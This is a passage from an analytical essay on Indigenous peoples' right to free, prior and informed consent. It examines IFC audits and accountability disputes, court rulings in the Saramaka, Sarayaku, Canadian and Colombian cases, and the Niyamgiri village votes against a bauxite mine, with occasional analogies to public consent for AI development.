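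The audits measure what the IFC has published, which is not quite the same as whether people consented. The IFC told Salcito that it holds documents on consent but will not release them, and she counted missing documents as missing consent. That is harsh, but it is hard to see what else an outsider could do. There is also a bias in the other direction that cannot be corrected from the data. The IFC sends proposals that might need consent to senior management early and drops those that look too difficult, so some peoples may have stopped IFC finance without appearing in the data.

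The reasons clients gave for not seeking consent are more damaging than the totals, because they contradict one another. In India, clients held that families with individual land titles had no communal rights to protect, while a highway company treated families without titles as squatters and left them out of its compensation plan. In China and Vietnam, clients reasoned that almost all rural land was collective or state-owned, so nobody's land was distinctively Indigenous. Clients also considered two Indian households too few to need a consent process, and the ethnic groups in one Vietnamese case too many and too diverse.

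Salcito's conclusion that none of these exceptions is in the standard is slightly too strong. A footnote applies the IFC's general resettlement standard instead where people individually hold legal title. But the footnote covers only relocation, so it does not excuse a client from seeking consent to the loss of shared forests or sacred sites.

The IFC's decisions about timing were similarly contradictory. It considered oil and gas exploration in Colombia and Paraguay too early for consent, partly because it saw the impacts as temporary. But surveyors cut long grids of trails through the land, and the purpose of exploration is to find something to extract. In India and Malaysia, the IFC financed companies after Indigenous people had lost the land, when it was too late for consent to be prior. If the developers of a superintelligence could choose when to seek consent, they might call early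 research too preliminary to need public agreement and then present the finished system as an accomplished fact.

Where the IFC did look for consent, it often relied on the host country's own procedure. Under Colombian law, prior consultation is required but carries no veto. The IFC accepted this procedure even though it had said, when announcing its policy change in 2011, that the legitimacy of consent "requires agreement". Results varied. At Puerto Bahía, a port on the Caribbean coast, a 2017 check found that the company had kept its promises and the communities were satisfied. For the Elecnorte transmission line, which would affect 170 Indigenous communities, the company claimed to have free consent, but the communities sued, alleging fraud, and a court ordered a new consultation.

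Africa Oil's project in Kenya shows that a signed agreement can be weak evidence of consent. The company reported an agreement with the Turkana people, but when Oxfam, a development charity, checked, it found that the communities had received only two copies. The person holding one was away, the person holding the other could not find it, and residents did not know what the agreement contained. Less than four months after the signing, Turkana people blocked the road and halted operations.

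### Whether the IFC missed projects

The IFC says there are few cases because it rarely invests in projects that affect Indigenous peoples. Salcito's second audit tested this claim, starting with all 1,010 high-risk and medium-risk projects in the IFC's portfolio between January 2012 and May 2020. Of these, 729 were in countries with recognised Indigenous communities. From those 729, she kept the 561 on rural or undeveloped sites, then removed nearly 60 in regions where Indigenous peoples were confirmed to be absent. This left 502 projects to which the standard might have applied.

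The figure of 502 is an upper limit, because a project in rural Kenya or Peru may affect no Indigenous people. Salcito found confirmed signs of potential risk to Indigenous peoples in at least 125 cases, which is the better number to compare with the 29. Complaints also suggest that Performance Standard 7 is applied too rarely. Between 2012 and June 2020, the IFC's ombudsman reported on 42 complaints about projects under the 2012 standards, and ten raised Indigenous issues. In five of those ten, self-identified Indigenous peoples said the company had overlooked their rights, and the IFC's records confirm that nobody had applied the standard.

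One cause is how companies draw a project's boundary. When the Brazilian company Hidrovias do Brasil built a port near Barcarena with IFC finance, the assessment covered only the port zone. At least seven communities of quilombolas, the descendants of people who escaped slavery, live within five kilometres. Heavy soy trucks now pass close to some of them, and the damaged road has cut off one community, at least temporarily, from schools and clinics. These communities got no protection from the consent rule because nobody had counted them as affected.

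In its response to the first audit's recommendations, the IFC agreed that an expert on Indigenous rights should take part in the first screening of projects, that clients should explain how they concluded that no Indigenous peoples were present, and that its own decisions on consent should be more transparent. It did not agree that it had missed cases in which it needed consent. It also rejected a proposal to map its project sites against Indigenous territories, and maintained that outside consultants gave it enough expertise. Salcito notes that the IFC did not propose to carry out the recommendations it had accepted.

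### Upper Trishuli-1

Salcito's example of a success is Upper Trishuli-1, a large run-of-river hydroelectric project in Nepal, which diverts the river's flow instead of storing it behind a big reservoir. It entered her list of IFC projects in 2018. The site was government-owned forest, but local people used it communally, so the IFC concluded that the project required their consent. The project would also displace a small number of Indigenous families.

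The foreign consultant who ran the process worked with the Nepal Federation of Indigenous Nationalities, an umbrella organisation with a recognised national mandate to represent Indigenous peoples. They consulted ten communities and planned the meetings to account for gender balance, differences in social standing and existing rifts within the villages, so that the most powerful residents would not speak for everyone. The Indigenous communities, the company and local government negotiated an agreement that combined measures to reduce the project's harm with benefits for the communities. The company described the whole process, from sharing information to giving consent, in an Indigenous Peoples Plan that it added to its environmental and social assessment.

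Before the plan existed, the IFC had expected much less. It wrote that consent "will be based on compensation" for six affected families, together with benefits for the groups that use the forest. There turned out to be twelve families. More importantly, the IFC treated accepting compensation as consent, and it assumed the answer would be yes. A family may accept money for a house it is about to lose without agreeing to the dam.

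A smaller project in the same country shows how much depended on the people running the process. At the Kabeli dam, which the IFC took up in 2013, 13 households were going to lose land, and only one of them belonged to the Indigenous Limbu people. According to the project documents, consent was therefore unnecessary, even though the dam would affect four cultural sites that belonged to no single household. The same rule applied at Upper Trishuli-1, which displaced only twelve families.

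There is better evidence about the procedure at Upper Trishuli-1 than about what the villagers thought. Salcito relied on the project's documents, and the negotiated agreement is not public. Her list of ombudsman cases to June 2020 includes no complaint about the project, but this is weak evidence that villagers were satisfied, because communities take four years on average to complain after the IFC invests.

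### When the watchdog disagrees

People who believe the IFC has broken its own rules can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, its internal watchdog, which investigates and reports to the board. In a recent case from Cambodia, the watchdog and the IFC reached different conclusions. Two Cambodian organisations complained in 2022 on behalf of 18 people who had borrowed from IFC-backed microfinance lenders. Borrowers reported losing land, going hungry and taking children out of school to repay their debts.

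The ombudsman's June 2026 report found that the IFC had failed to follow its own policy. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) quotes the report's finding that lenders had accepted land inside Indigenous territories as collateral, which risked the loss of communal plots "without community consent". A collective right to consent is meant to prevent a bank from seizing a whole people's land because of one person's debt.

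IFC management argued that its sustainability rules covered what borrowers did with their loans, while other principles governed lending and repayment. The ombudsman disagreed. The board sided with management, declared that there had been no policy noncompliance, and approved a plan to help the 18 complainants use existing complaint procedures in Cambodia. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026), the board also suspended the ombudsman's other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and barred new ones. Janine Ferretti, the head of the ombudsman's office, announced her resignation the day after the board's response became public.

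The board's reading of its policy may have been defensible, since the standard was written with mines and dams in mind and a small loan is very different. But the board was deciding whether its own institution had done wrong, and it could overrule the only independent body that had investigated. An AI company would have the same conflict of interest if its board had the final say on whether the public had agreed.

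The World Bank Group is now merging the ombudsman with the Inspection Panel and a dispute resolution service. Its boards promised in June 2026 that the merger would not weaken existing protections. A lender also loses its influence over a project when it withdraws. In Papua New Guinea, the IFC required a consent process for an oil and gas exploration project, but ended its relationship with the company after the process had begun. In the Philippines, communities near coal plants are still seeking a remedy, although the IFC has sold its last shares in the bank that financed the plants.

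### The review that began in 2025

The IFC began revising its whole sustainability framework in 2025 with the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's investment insurer. This is the first update since 2012, according to the Bank Information Center's *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?*. The IFC originally planned a dialogue phase until early 2026, then two rounds of public consultation on a draft, ending in March 2028.

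The draft has taken longer than that plan implied. In April, IFC (2026) showed civil society groups slides that scheduled internal drafting until September. In November, *Climate Finance Needs Proof, not Promises*, an opinion piece carried by allAfrica, still described the first draft as "expected in the coming weeks". The new wording on consent is therefore unknown.

The slides summarise the demands of campaigners and Indigenous organisations, who want stronger requirements for consent and protection for peoples displaced by conflict or earlier projects, or whose territory is divided by a national border. For peoples in voluntary isolation, they want a ban on contact and buffer zones around their land. Like the UN Expert Mechanism, this last demand treats isolation itself as a refusal, so nobody needs to make contact to ask for consent. Accountability Console's *IFC's safeguard for forced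 displacement needs a makeover* reports that more than 30 civil society organisations criticised the resettlement standard in January 2026, and that Indigenous-led groups later added a submission on how it interacts with their rights. Both groups object to the design of the rules, not to companies that break them. Inclusive Development International's *A Stronger Sustainability Framework at the International Finance Corporation* proposes, among other reforms, an outright ban on forced evictions, which the present standard only tells clients to avoid.

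The Tallgrass Institute, which works with Indigenous peoples on corporate and investment policy, wants the IFC to recognise them as holders of rights. Its *Indigenous Peoples and the 2026 World Bank Annual Meetings* (2026) also argues that their participation must begin before individual mines reach the consultation stage, because national mineral strategies, new roads and financing decisions have already shaped what will happen to the land by then. In October 2026 the World Bank Group announced a target of $19 billion for metals and minerals over five years. Indigenous peoples may be able to refuse particular mines that result from this programme, but the Performance Standards give them no say over the programme itself.

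Others want to repair the broad community support test. Inclusive Development International's *Incorporation of a new Broad Community Support requirement* (2026), a submission to the review team, reports that the IFC had marked the test as not applicable to 124 projects, 72% of those counted. The IFC gave no reasons, and the projects included mines and large farms that almost certainly affect the people around them. Even where the IFC applies the test, its findings may not match residents' accounts. The IFC says it confirmed broad community support for the expansion of the BUA cement plant in north-west Nigeria during a site visit in August 2022. The head of an organisation that works with five communities near the plant writes in allAfrica that none of the community leaders he spoke to remembers being consulted before the company expanded onto their families' farmland. He is a campaigner,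 and the IFC may have evidence he has not seen. He wants the World Bank's directors to require independent verification of claims of community support before anyone labels a project climate-aligned.

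## Saramaka and Sarayaku: courts that tie consent to the size of a project

A development bank can insist on consent only while it still has money to withhold, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights can hold a state responsible whoever finances the project. The Court rules on breaches of the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that does not mention Indigenous peoples. In two cases about South American rainforest, it nevertheless interpreted the Convention, mainly its right to property, as requiring states to consult Indigenous peoples and, for the most harmful projects, to obtain their consent.

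### Saramaka v. Suriname

The Saramaka are a people of roughly 30,000, many of whom live along the Upper Suriname River. Their ancestors escaped from slavery into the forest, so they do not descend from the people who lived there before colonisation. The Court still gave them the protection it gives Indigenous peoples, because they have their own customs and a comparable bond with their territory. A people can therefore hold the right without having been there first. The right still seems to depend on a shared territory and way of life, which the public of a modern state has only in a much looser sense.

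Under Surinamese law the state owned all natural resources, and the Saramaka had at most permission to use the land. Between 1997 and 2004 the government issued at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions in their territory, some to foreign companies. Rudy Strijk, a district commissioner, testified that it was "not necessary" to consult the Saramaka about the logging because nobody had reported sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots in the area.

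The evidence in *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007) contradicted him. The anthropologist Richard Price submitted a map on which the Saramaka had made hundreds of marks for the trees they use for boats, roofs and cooking oil. A second expert, Peter Poole, mapped their hunting and fishing grounds inside the concessions. The loggers' poorly built bridges blocked creeks, flooding parts of the forest and cutting off water for drinking, fishing and irrigation. Robert Goodland, who visited the area, described the work as "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible".

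The Saramaka's representatives wanted the right to give or withhold consent to any activity that might affect their territory. The Court did not recognize so broad a right, because the Convention allows the law to subordinate property to "the interest of society". It held that a state may restrict a people's property rights if the restriction has a basis in existing law, is necessary and proportionate, and pursues a legitimate aim in a democratic society. But no restriction may deny the group's survival as a tribal people. To prevent that, the state must ensure that the people participates effectively in any development plan within its territory and receives a reasonable share of the benefits. The state must also have independent and competent experts assess the environmental and social impact before it issues a concession.

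Participation usually means consultation, which must begin early, follow the people's own way of making decisions and aim at agreement. For "large-scale development or investment projects that would have a major impact", the Court also required free, prior and informed consent. It relied on UN experts and on Suriname's admission that the level of consultation depends on the rights at stake. A later paragraph of the judgment describes the threshold as a profound impact on the people's property rights over a large part of its territory. The Court did not define either threshold by a number of hectares or villages, so a mine that ruined the land of a single village might not require consent.

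The Court did not have to apply this rule to any project in the case. Large-scale mining had not yet begun in Saramaka territory, and Suriname lost because it had ignored all three safeguards when it issued the logging and small gold-mining concessions. The Saramaka had no tradition of using gold, but Suriname still had to consult them because gold mining would affect the waterways they did use. The duty to consult therefore depends on the harm a project may do as well as on who has a claim to what it extracts.

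Suriname then asked how much impact was acceptable and warned that an unbalanced reading of the judgment could obstruct the country's development. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered in an August 2008 interpretation that set no figure. It explained that survival as a tribal people means much more than staying alive and includes keeping a distinct culture and a special relationship with the land. It also required impact assessments to consider the cumulative effect of existing and proposed projects.

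### What Suriname did next

The 2007 judgment gave Suriname three years to mark out the Saramaka's territory and grant them collective title to it. The government also had to review existing concessions, change its laws on consultation and consent, pay $675,000 into a community development fund, and finance radio broadcasts of parts of the judgment in the Saramaka language. Until the Saramaka had their title, neither the state nor companies acting with its tolerance could do anything that affected the territory without the Saramaka's consent. This temporary rule was stricter than the Court's general rule because it covered projects of any size.

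Suriname complied with the cheaper orders but did not grant the land title. In *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2018), an order on compliance, the Court confirmed that the government had paid the full sum in 2009 and financed the broadcasts, but the title was by then almost eight years late. The government blamed a "crisis of authority" after the death of a Saramaka leader and a lack of unanimity among the clans. It had made a similar argument at the start of the case, when it objected that the petitioners had not consulted the Saramaka's paramount leader. The Court was right to reject that objection, because otherwise a state could use any disagreement within a people to avoid its duties.

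Suriname also amended its mining agreement with the gold company IAMGOLD in April 2013. The Saramaka's representatives said that the amendment directly affected 33 of their communities and that nobody had consulted them. The government denied that it had granted a new concession, but it did not give the Court a copy of the agreement or any evidence for its account. The Court concluded that the amendment could have much the same effect as a new concession and found Suriname in breach of its order.

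Others have described a similar pattern. Both ENDS, a Dutch environmental organisation, reported in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* that the government was not applying the consent standard or carrying out impact assessments, although the ruling had raised awareness of tribal peoples' rights. The International Land Coalition's *The greenest country in the world?* (2024) describes a road that the logging company Palmera had recently built through the territory. Both are campaigning groups, but the Court's own findings support their accounts.

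In 2007 the Court found that Surinamese law offered the Saramaka no effective remedy, partly because its mining law allowed claims only by people with a registered right to land. But in 2024 a court in Suriname halted development on hundreds of thousands of hectares of rainforest after twelve Indigenous and Maroon groups applied for an injunction (Maroons, like the Saramaka, descend from people who escaped slavery). The Surinamese court held that the government cannot grant land without consent, according to Mongabay's *Court approves injunction filed on behalf of twelve Indigenous and maroon groups* (2024). A national judge can stop a project much more directly than the Inter-American Court can.

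### Sarayaku v. Ecuador

The Sarayaku are a Kichwa people in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In the late 1990s Ecuador let a private oil company explore their territory without consulting them. Oil companies look for oil by cutting lines through the forest, burying explosive charges along them and recording the echoes. The company placed more than 1,400 kg of high-grade explosives in the territory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ecuador*. The case summary *Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) describes stand-offs and threats as the company moved further into the territory, felled trees, destroyed caves and polluted drinking water.

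In *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Court held unanimously that Ecuador had violated the people's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. It also found that the explosives had put their lives and physical integrity at grave risk. Because Ecuador had not consulted the Sarayaku at all, the Court could find against it without deciding whether they had the right to refuse.

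Brunner and Quintana (2012), in *The Duty to Consult in the Inter-American System*, point out two novelties. The Court recognised for the first time that a state had violated the collective rights of a people, not only the individual rights of its members. It also held that the duty to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that directly affect them had become a general principle of international law. If so, states owe this duty even if they never ratified Convention 169, though courts in other regions can disagree.

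Sarayaku also casts doubt on the IFC's view that oil exploration in Colombia and Paraguay was too early a stage to require consent. Even temporary exploration can leave explosives buried in the ground, as it did in that case.

The Court ordered Ecuador to clear the explosives, consult the Sarayaku before any future extraction, train officials in Indigenous rights and publicly acknowledge its responsibility at a ceremony on Sarayaku land. ESCR-Net's *Pueblo Indígena Kichwa de Sarayaku vs. Ecuador* records that the Court also awarded $90,000 for material damage and $1,250,000 for other harm. Ecuador paid, and in 2014 its ministers apologised in Sarayaku territory. When the Court reviewed compliance in 2016, the removal of the explosives and the reform of consultation law were still outstanding. Like Suriname, Ecuador had paid compensation without changing how it makes decisions about land.

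### The sliding scale

No single ruling sets out the whole sliding scale, so the steps below combine the two judgments with Canadian case law, James Anaya's 2009 report as UN Special Rapporteur and the 2018 study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

1. If a people's claim is weak or the likely effect on it is minor, the state gives notice, discloses information and discusses any concerns.
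2. If a project may affect the people's land or resources, the state consults it early and in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement. Under the Saramaka judgment it must also share the benefits and obtain an independent impact assessment.
3. If the impact would be significant and direct, there is a strong presumption that the project should not go ahead without consent. This is Anaya's formulation, and he added that the presumption may harden into a prohibition. The UN Expert Mechanism cites the same passage for a firmer rule, that the state needs consent.
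4. If a large project would have a major impact on the territory, or if any project would relocate the people, leave hazardous waste on its land or threaten its existence, the state must obtain consent.

The UN Expert Mechanism places a project on the scale according to the nature, size and duration of the activity and its long-term effects, including damage to communal land and to a people's cultural integrity. It also considers the cumulative effect of earlier encroachments and the historical inequities the people has suffered. Because size is only one factor, a small building on a burial ground might rank above a large one on land that nobody uses.

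The history of the Saramaka shows why cumulative harm matters. In the 1960s the Afobaka dam flooded land that they regard as theirs and displaced many of them. The Court declined to rule on the dam's continuing effects because the body that referred the case had mentioned the dam only as background. But a mine takes a larger share of a people's remaining territory if a reservoir has already flooded part of it. Without a cumulative test, a government could also divide one large project into ten small ones and keep each below the threshold for consent. Häggström warns against approving AI models one release at a time for the same reason.

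### Canada: from consultation to title

Canadian courts developed their own scale for consultation. *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004) concerned logging on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the Pacific coast. The Haida claimed title to the islands but had not yet proved it in court. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to consult them before the claim was settled, and that the depth of consultation would depend on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the potential harm. Notice and discussion might be enough for a weak claim and a minor effect, while a strong claim and a serious effect would call for "deep consultation", which could include a formal role in the decision and written reasons. The ruling did not give the Haida a veto while their claim remained unproven.

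Under *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), once a court has recognised that a people holds title to land, the government needs the people's consent to use that land or must justify going ahead without it. Canadian law therefore considers how firmly a people has established its right as well as how much harm a project would do. The weakness of this approach is that the strongest protection may come only after decades of litigation. The Inter-American Court, by contrast, did not hold the lack of title against the Saramaka, because Suriname had failed to grant it.

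The most recent test concerned a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario, which would replace 37 hectares of old forest. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, approved the site in January 2024, and Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin community, challenged the approval. The Commission had concluded that it could not determine how to implement the UN Declaration and had to follow existing consultation law.

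In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, decided on 19 February 2025, Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court disagreed. She quashed the approval and ordered the regulator and the developer to consult Kebaowek again, in line with the consent standard, by 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *UNDRIP at the Federal Court* (2025), this was the first time the court had directly addressed the Declaration's role in the duty to consult. OKT Law (2025), a Canadian law firm, called the decision an important victory and emphasised that consultation must now take account of the Indigenous group's own laws. Another firm, Fasken, emphasised in *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) that consent amounts to a "right to a robust process".

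Both descriptions are fair, so the ruling is hard to classify. The Equity, a local newspaper, quotes Blackhawk noting that article 29 of the Declaration requires consent for the disposal of hazardous materials on Indigenous land. Yet she ordered a better consultation process. If Kebaowek still refuses after that, the regulator could presumably approve the site, provided it has consulted properly. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of article 29, but Canadian courts use the Declaration to interpret the duty to consult, which has never included a general veto.

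*Kebaowek's Win at the Federal Court is being Appealed* reports that the ruling went to appeal. In May 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed a separate appeal by the developer, over a permit for the same site under the Species at Risk Act, which protects wildlife. Campaigners welcomed that decision in *Massive Legal Win for Kebaowek First Nation And Allies* (2026), but it did not settle what consent requires. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in *Gitxaala v. British Columbia*, has taken a similar view of the Declaration's status to the Federal Court's. Torys (2026), also a law firm, reads *Gitxaala* and the Federal Court's Kebaowek ruling as holding that federal and provincial statutes have already brought the Declaration and the principles of consent into Canadian law, without further legislation.

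### Colombia: three situations that require consent

Colombia's Constitutional Court has drawn a clearer line. In a judgment of March 2011 it recognised three situations in which consent is mandatory:

- the project would displace an Indigenous people;
- it would involve storing toxic waste; or
- it would put the group's existence at risk.

The first two match articles 10 and 29 of the Declaration, and the third resembles the survival test in Saramaka. Bolivia's Constitutional Court had recognised similar situations in 2010. These are exceptions to the ordinary Colombian rule, under which a people must be consulted but cannot refuse. (The Colombian court's rulings on municipal votes about mining belong to a different branch of law.)

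The Colombian list would probably have given Kebaowek a stronger position, because a people there could refuse a toxic waste site without showing how much harm it would do. Fixed categories are also easier to apply than a test of "major impact". But a mine that poisoned a river without displacing anyone might fall outside them unless the people could show that it threatened their existence. In other judgments the Colombian court has partly filled this gap by generally accepting that large-scale development on Indigenous land needs consent.

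### When a state may override a refusal

Even a firm refusal does not always end a project. A state in the Inter-American system may proceed if it meets the Saramaka conditions for restricting property rights and does not endanger the people's survival. Canada's test in Tsilhqot'in is similar, but it also judges the project's objective from the Indigenous community's perspective.

In both systems the state bears the burden of proof. The UN Expert Mechanism agrees, and adds that an override must come with mitigation measures, compensation, a share of the benefits and remedies for any rights the state has violated. It also says the people should be able to challenge the decision before a court or an administrative body. The burden mattered in the IAMGOLD dispute, where Suriname offered assertions without evidence and the Court drew its conclusions from what the Saramaka had supplied, including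 a letter from their traditional authorities and a press report in which the company's chief executive spoke of gaining access to new concessions.

The legal authorities are less clear about whether a state can override a refusal at the top of the scale. Under the Saramaka judgment, no public benefit can justify a project that would deny a people's survival, and the Colombian court calls consent mandatory in its three situations. The UN experts, however, start from article 46 of the Declaration, which allows limits on rights in principle, and conclude only that large projects will often be difficult to justify. The most consistent reading is that the state's power to override narrows as the harm grows and disappears when the people's existence is at stake, though no court has stated the rule in quite those terms.

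### Who measures the impact

A sliding scale gives considerable power to whoever decides how serious a project's effects are, and critics object that this is often the party that wants the project. A government or company must consult the people affected if it rates the impact as moderate, but may have to accept their refusal if it rates the impact as major, so it has an incentive to choose the lower rating.

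Both cases support the criticism. Strijk used a short list of sites that officials considered important to decide that the logging required no consultation. Suriname told the Court that its concessions had not affected traditional interests, although it had never assessed them. In Sarayaku, a firm working for the oil company handled the environmental impact plan without the people's participation, and the Court found that the plan ignored social, spiritual and cultural effects. The problem also arises when a company commissions a study. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Suriname's Bakuis Bauxite Mine* presents an independent review of a draft assessment for a mine linked to Alcoa and BHP Billiton. The reviewers wanted to show how to correct the draft's deficiencies and to help the affected people understand what the mine might do to them.

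Defenders of the scale reply that the law does not leave measurement to the project's sponsor. The Saramaka judgment requires independent and technically capable assessors, and the UN Expert Mechanism says Indigenous peoples should have a major role in determining whether a project affects them and how badly, partly because they may notice harms that outsiders miss. Price's map of useful trees is a good example of such local knowledge.

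This answers the objection well in principle but only partly in practice. A major role does not include the final say, so a judge has to decide if the two sides disagree about the impact. The Saramaka judgment also puts the independent assessors under the supervision of the state, which in Suriname claimed to own the timber and the gold. Judges can correct a dishonest assessment, but usually after the harm has begun. The Saramaka filed their petition in 2000 and won in 2007, ten years after the government started issuing the concessions, and by then the loggers had blocked the creeks.

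## Niyamgiri: twelve village votes that stopped a mine

Unlike the Saramaka, villagers in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha (formerly Orissa), in eastern India, had a chance to refuse a bauxite mine before anyone started digging. About 8,000 Dongria Kondh live in these hills, which cover some 250 square kilometres, and believe that their deity, Niyam Raja, lives there too. Their neighbours include the Kutia Kondh, Dalits (whom the caste system traditionally treated as untouchable) and cattle-herding Goudas. All these groups depend on the forest and its streams.

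### A refinery before its mine

Vedanta, a mining group then listed in London, wanted the bauxite (aluminium ore) for its refinery at Lanjigarh, at the foot of the hills. Down To Earth (2013), an Indian environmental magazine, put the deposit at 72 million tonnes. The state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation would hold the lease, in a joint venture with Sterlite, another company in the group, so the state government had a commercial interest in a project it also helped to regulate.

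The companies built the refinery before the villages voted on the mine. According to Justice Radhakrishnan's judgment in *Orissa Mining Corporation Ltd vs Ministry Of Environment & Forest & Ors* (2013), Sterlite applied for environmental clearance in 2003 and stated that there was no forest land within ten kilometres. The environment ministry approved the refinery in September 2004 as a project separate from the mine. Two months later, the state told the ministry that the refinery needed about 59 hectares of forest. By 2014, Vedanta had invested 500 billion rupees ($8.1 billion) in a refinery, smelter and power plant near the hills, according to Mines and Communities' *Final nail plunged into Vedanta's Nyamgiri coffin* (2014). Spending on that scale puts pressure on later decision-makers to approve the project. An AI company that built its data centres before seeking consent to a training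 run would probably create the same pressure.

The Supreme Court favoured the mine at first. In 2007 it offered to consider approval if Sterlite and its partners accepted conditions that included an annual payment for local development of 5% of the project's pre-tax profit or 100 million rupees, whichever was higher. They accepted, and in August 2008 the Court allowed the use of about 661 hectares of forest, subject to the ministry's final approval. The state had held public hearings in 2003, but the ministry's forest advisers later noted that nobody had consulted the most vulnerable tribal groups.

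The Forest Rights Act of 2006 gave those groups a stronger position. Parliament passed it to correct the "historical injustice" of governments taking over forests without recording the rights of the people living in them. It covers Scheduled Tribes (groups listed in the constitution) who live in and depend on the forest, and other forest dwellers who have been there for at least three generations. They can claim rights to farm plots, grazing, forest produce and common forest they have traditionally protected. The most vulnerable tribes can also claim tenure over their habitat. The gram sabha, an assembly of all the adults in a village, begins the process of determining these rights. In August 2009, according to India Together, the environment ministry issued a circular requiring the gram sabha's consent before forest land could be used for another purpose.

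Odisha argued that nobody lived on the plateau Vedanta wanted to mine. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, replied that people could have rights on a hilltop without living there, and refused final clearance on 24 August 2010. The Orissa Mining Corporation asked the Supreme Court to overturn his decision.

### What the Court asked the villages

On 18 April 2013 the Court accepted the state's strongest argument, that it owned the minerals under the forest and that the Forest Rights Act had not changed this. But the constitution protects freedom of worship, and a 1996 law on village government in tribal areas makes gram sabhas competent to safeguard their people's customs and cultural identity. The judges therefore left the gram sabhas to consider whether the Dongria Kondh and others had religious rights over the hills, and whether a mine ten kilometres from the sacred summit would affect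 Niyam Raja's home. If it did, the state had to protect the right to worship him. Villagers had six weeks to file any other claims.

The Court gave the assemblies three months to decide and the ministry another two months to make a final decision "in the light of" their conclusions. It also ordered a judicial officer of district judge rank to observe the proceedings and sign minutes certifying that neither the companies nor the state or central government had influenced them.

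The Court had the villagers determine what their rights were and whether the mine would damage them, but the ministry kept the final decision. National Herald's *Niyamgiri* therefore slightly overstates the judgment when it says local communities got "a final say". The Court mentioned the UN Declaration but relied on Indian law. Its order required less than full consent but was far more specific than most statements of the consent standard, because it named the deciding body, the deadline and the witness.

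### The twelve assemblies

The Court had not listed the villages, so the state government chose twelve of the 112 in the hill range, seven in Rayagada district and five in Kalahandi. It scheduled the assemblies between 18 July and 19 August 2013. In Business Today's *Tribals in Orissa's Niyamgiri hills reject Vedanta's bauxite mining project*, the head of the Kalahandi administration explains that the state selected villages within a radius of 1.5 kilometres because only these fell in the mining zone. That may be a reasonable way to find the people who would hear the blasting, but it is likely to miss people who worship the mountain and live farther away.

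The central government's tribal affairs ministry had objected in June. In a letter quoted by Down To Earth, it told Odisha that the state could not choose the villages arbitrarily and that the people had to settle the matter by filing claims. Odisha went ahead with its list. A worker for the charity ActionAid said that more than 60 villages had filed community claims that officials had yet to verify.

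All twelve assemblies rejected the mine unanimously, meaning that everyone who took part opposed it. Press reports give the turnout for five villages:

| Village | Order of meeting | Adults who took part | Adults in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serkapadi | 1st | 38 | 46 |
| Kesarpadi | 2nd | 33 | 36 |
| Palberi | 5th | 15 | 16 |
| Khambesi | 11th | 50 | 72 |
| Jarapa | 12th | 12 | 16 |

Together, 148 of 186 adults took part, or about 80%. At Kesarpadi, 23 of the 33 participants were women, according to India Environment Portal's *Palli sabha rejects bauxite mining in Niyamgiri hills*. The eighth assembly, at Ijurupa, consisted of four members of one family. Down To Earth describes them huddling in a tent in heavy rain while 15 cars, a district judge, paramilitary forces and scores of journalists waited outside.

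Villagers told the assemblies what they would lose to the mine, including streams, fruit trees, land for millet and their god. At Kunakadu, Tunguru Majhi addressed the district judge, Pramod Kumar Jena, for 20 minutes while Jena took notes. Each assembly then passed a resolution, which the state had to forward to the environment ministry.

The assemblies also had to respond to a report in which the state claimed to have settled the villages' forest rights. The report recognised small, separate areas, such as less than an acre of a stream, and counted village shrines but not the hills as places of worship. Nine of the first ten assemblies rejected it. Villagers complained that officials had tricked them into signing it.

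A Vedanta official interpreted the votes differently, pointing out that no assembly had discussed whether mining would affect worship at the summit and that no village had filed a fresh community claim to the mining site. But the villagers had claimed the entire range as sacred, which answers the Court's question about the mining site. The official's point about paperwork was stronger, because the Dongria Kondh had made their claim to the whole range only verbally.

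Whether the votes were free is harder to judge. The state was a partner in the mine, and Amnesty UK's *Vedanta* (2013) accuses it of trying to put pressure on the villagers. People who speak in front of their neighbours can also feel pressure from them. Down To Earth's *Palli sabha takes a dig at Odisha government for lack of education* reports that about 200 Dongria Kondh stood outside the meeting at Tadijhola, the only non-tribal village on the list. They had no say in the meeting, but a Gouda villager who wanted a job at the mine might have hesitated to say so in front of them. The judge's certificate covered influence by companies and governments, not by neighbours. Still, social pressure alone seems unlikely to have produced twelve unanimous refusals when the company and the state both wanted the mine and it offered the prospect of jobs.

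### Why the refusal held

The environment ministry rejected the mine in January 2014, more than four months after the last assembly. "We rejected it after the local panchayats rejected," said the minister, Veerappa Moily, referring to village governing bodies (Tickell, 2014, *INDIA SAVES 'AVATAR TRIBE' FROM MINE*).

Unlike the Saramaka, the villagers had a statutory right. The Forest Rights Act required officials to deal with forest dwellers' claims, and the ministry could cite breaches of the Act as grounds for refusing the clearance the mine needed.

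The Supreme Court's order specified who would decide, so the state could not look for a more agreeable body to consult. Unlike the IFC's procedure, it also prevented anyone who wanted the mine from issuing the certificate. But Odisha could still choose the villages, and the order would have been stronger if the Court had removed that power too.

Timing mattered just as much. Mining had not begun, so the ministry could respect the refusal by withholding a permit. If mining had already begun, the ministry would have had to close a working mine, and it could not have restored the hilltop.

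Politics also helped the villages. The ministry that received their decisions had already refused the mine in 2010, and the Vedanta official told Down To Earth that he expected Narendra Modi to be more helpful as prime minister. But the project has remained stalled since Modi took office in May 2014, so the refusal did not depend only on a sympathetic government.

### Whether a few villages should decide

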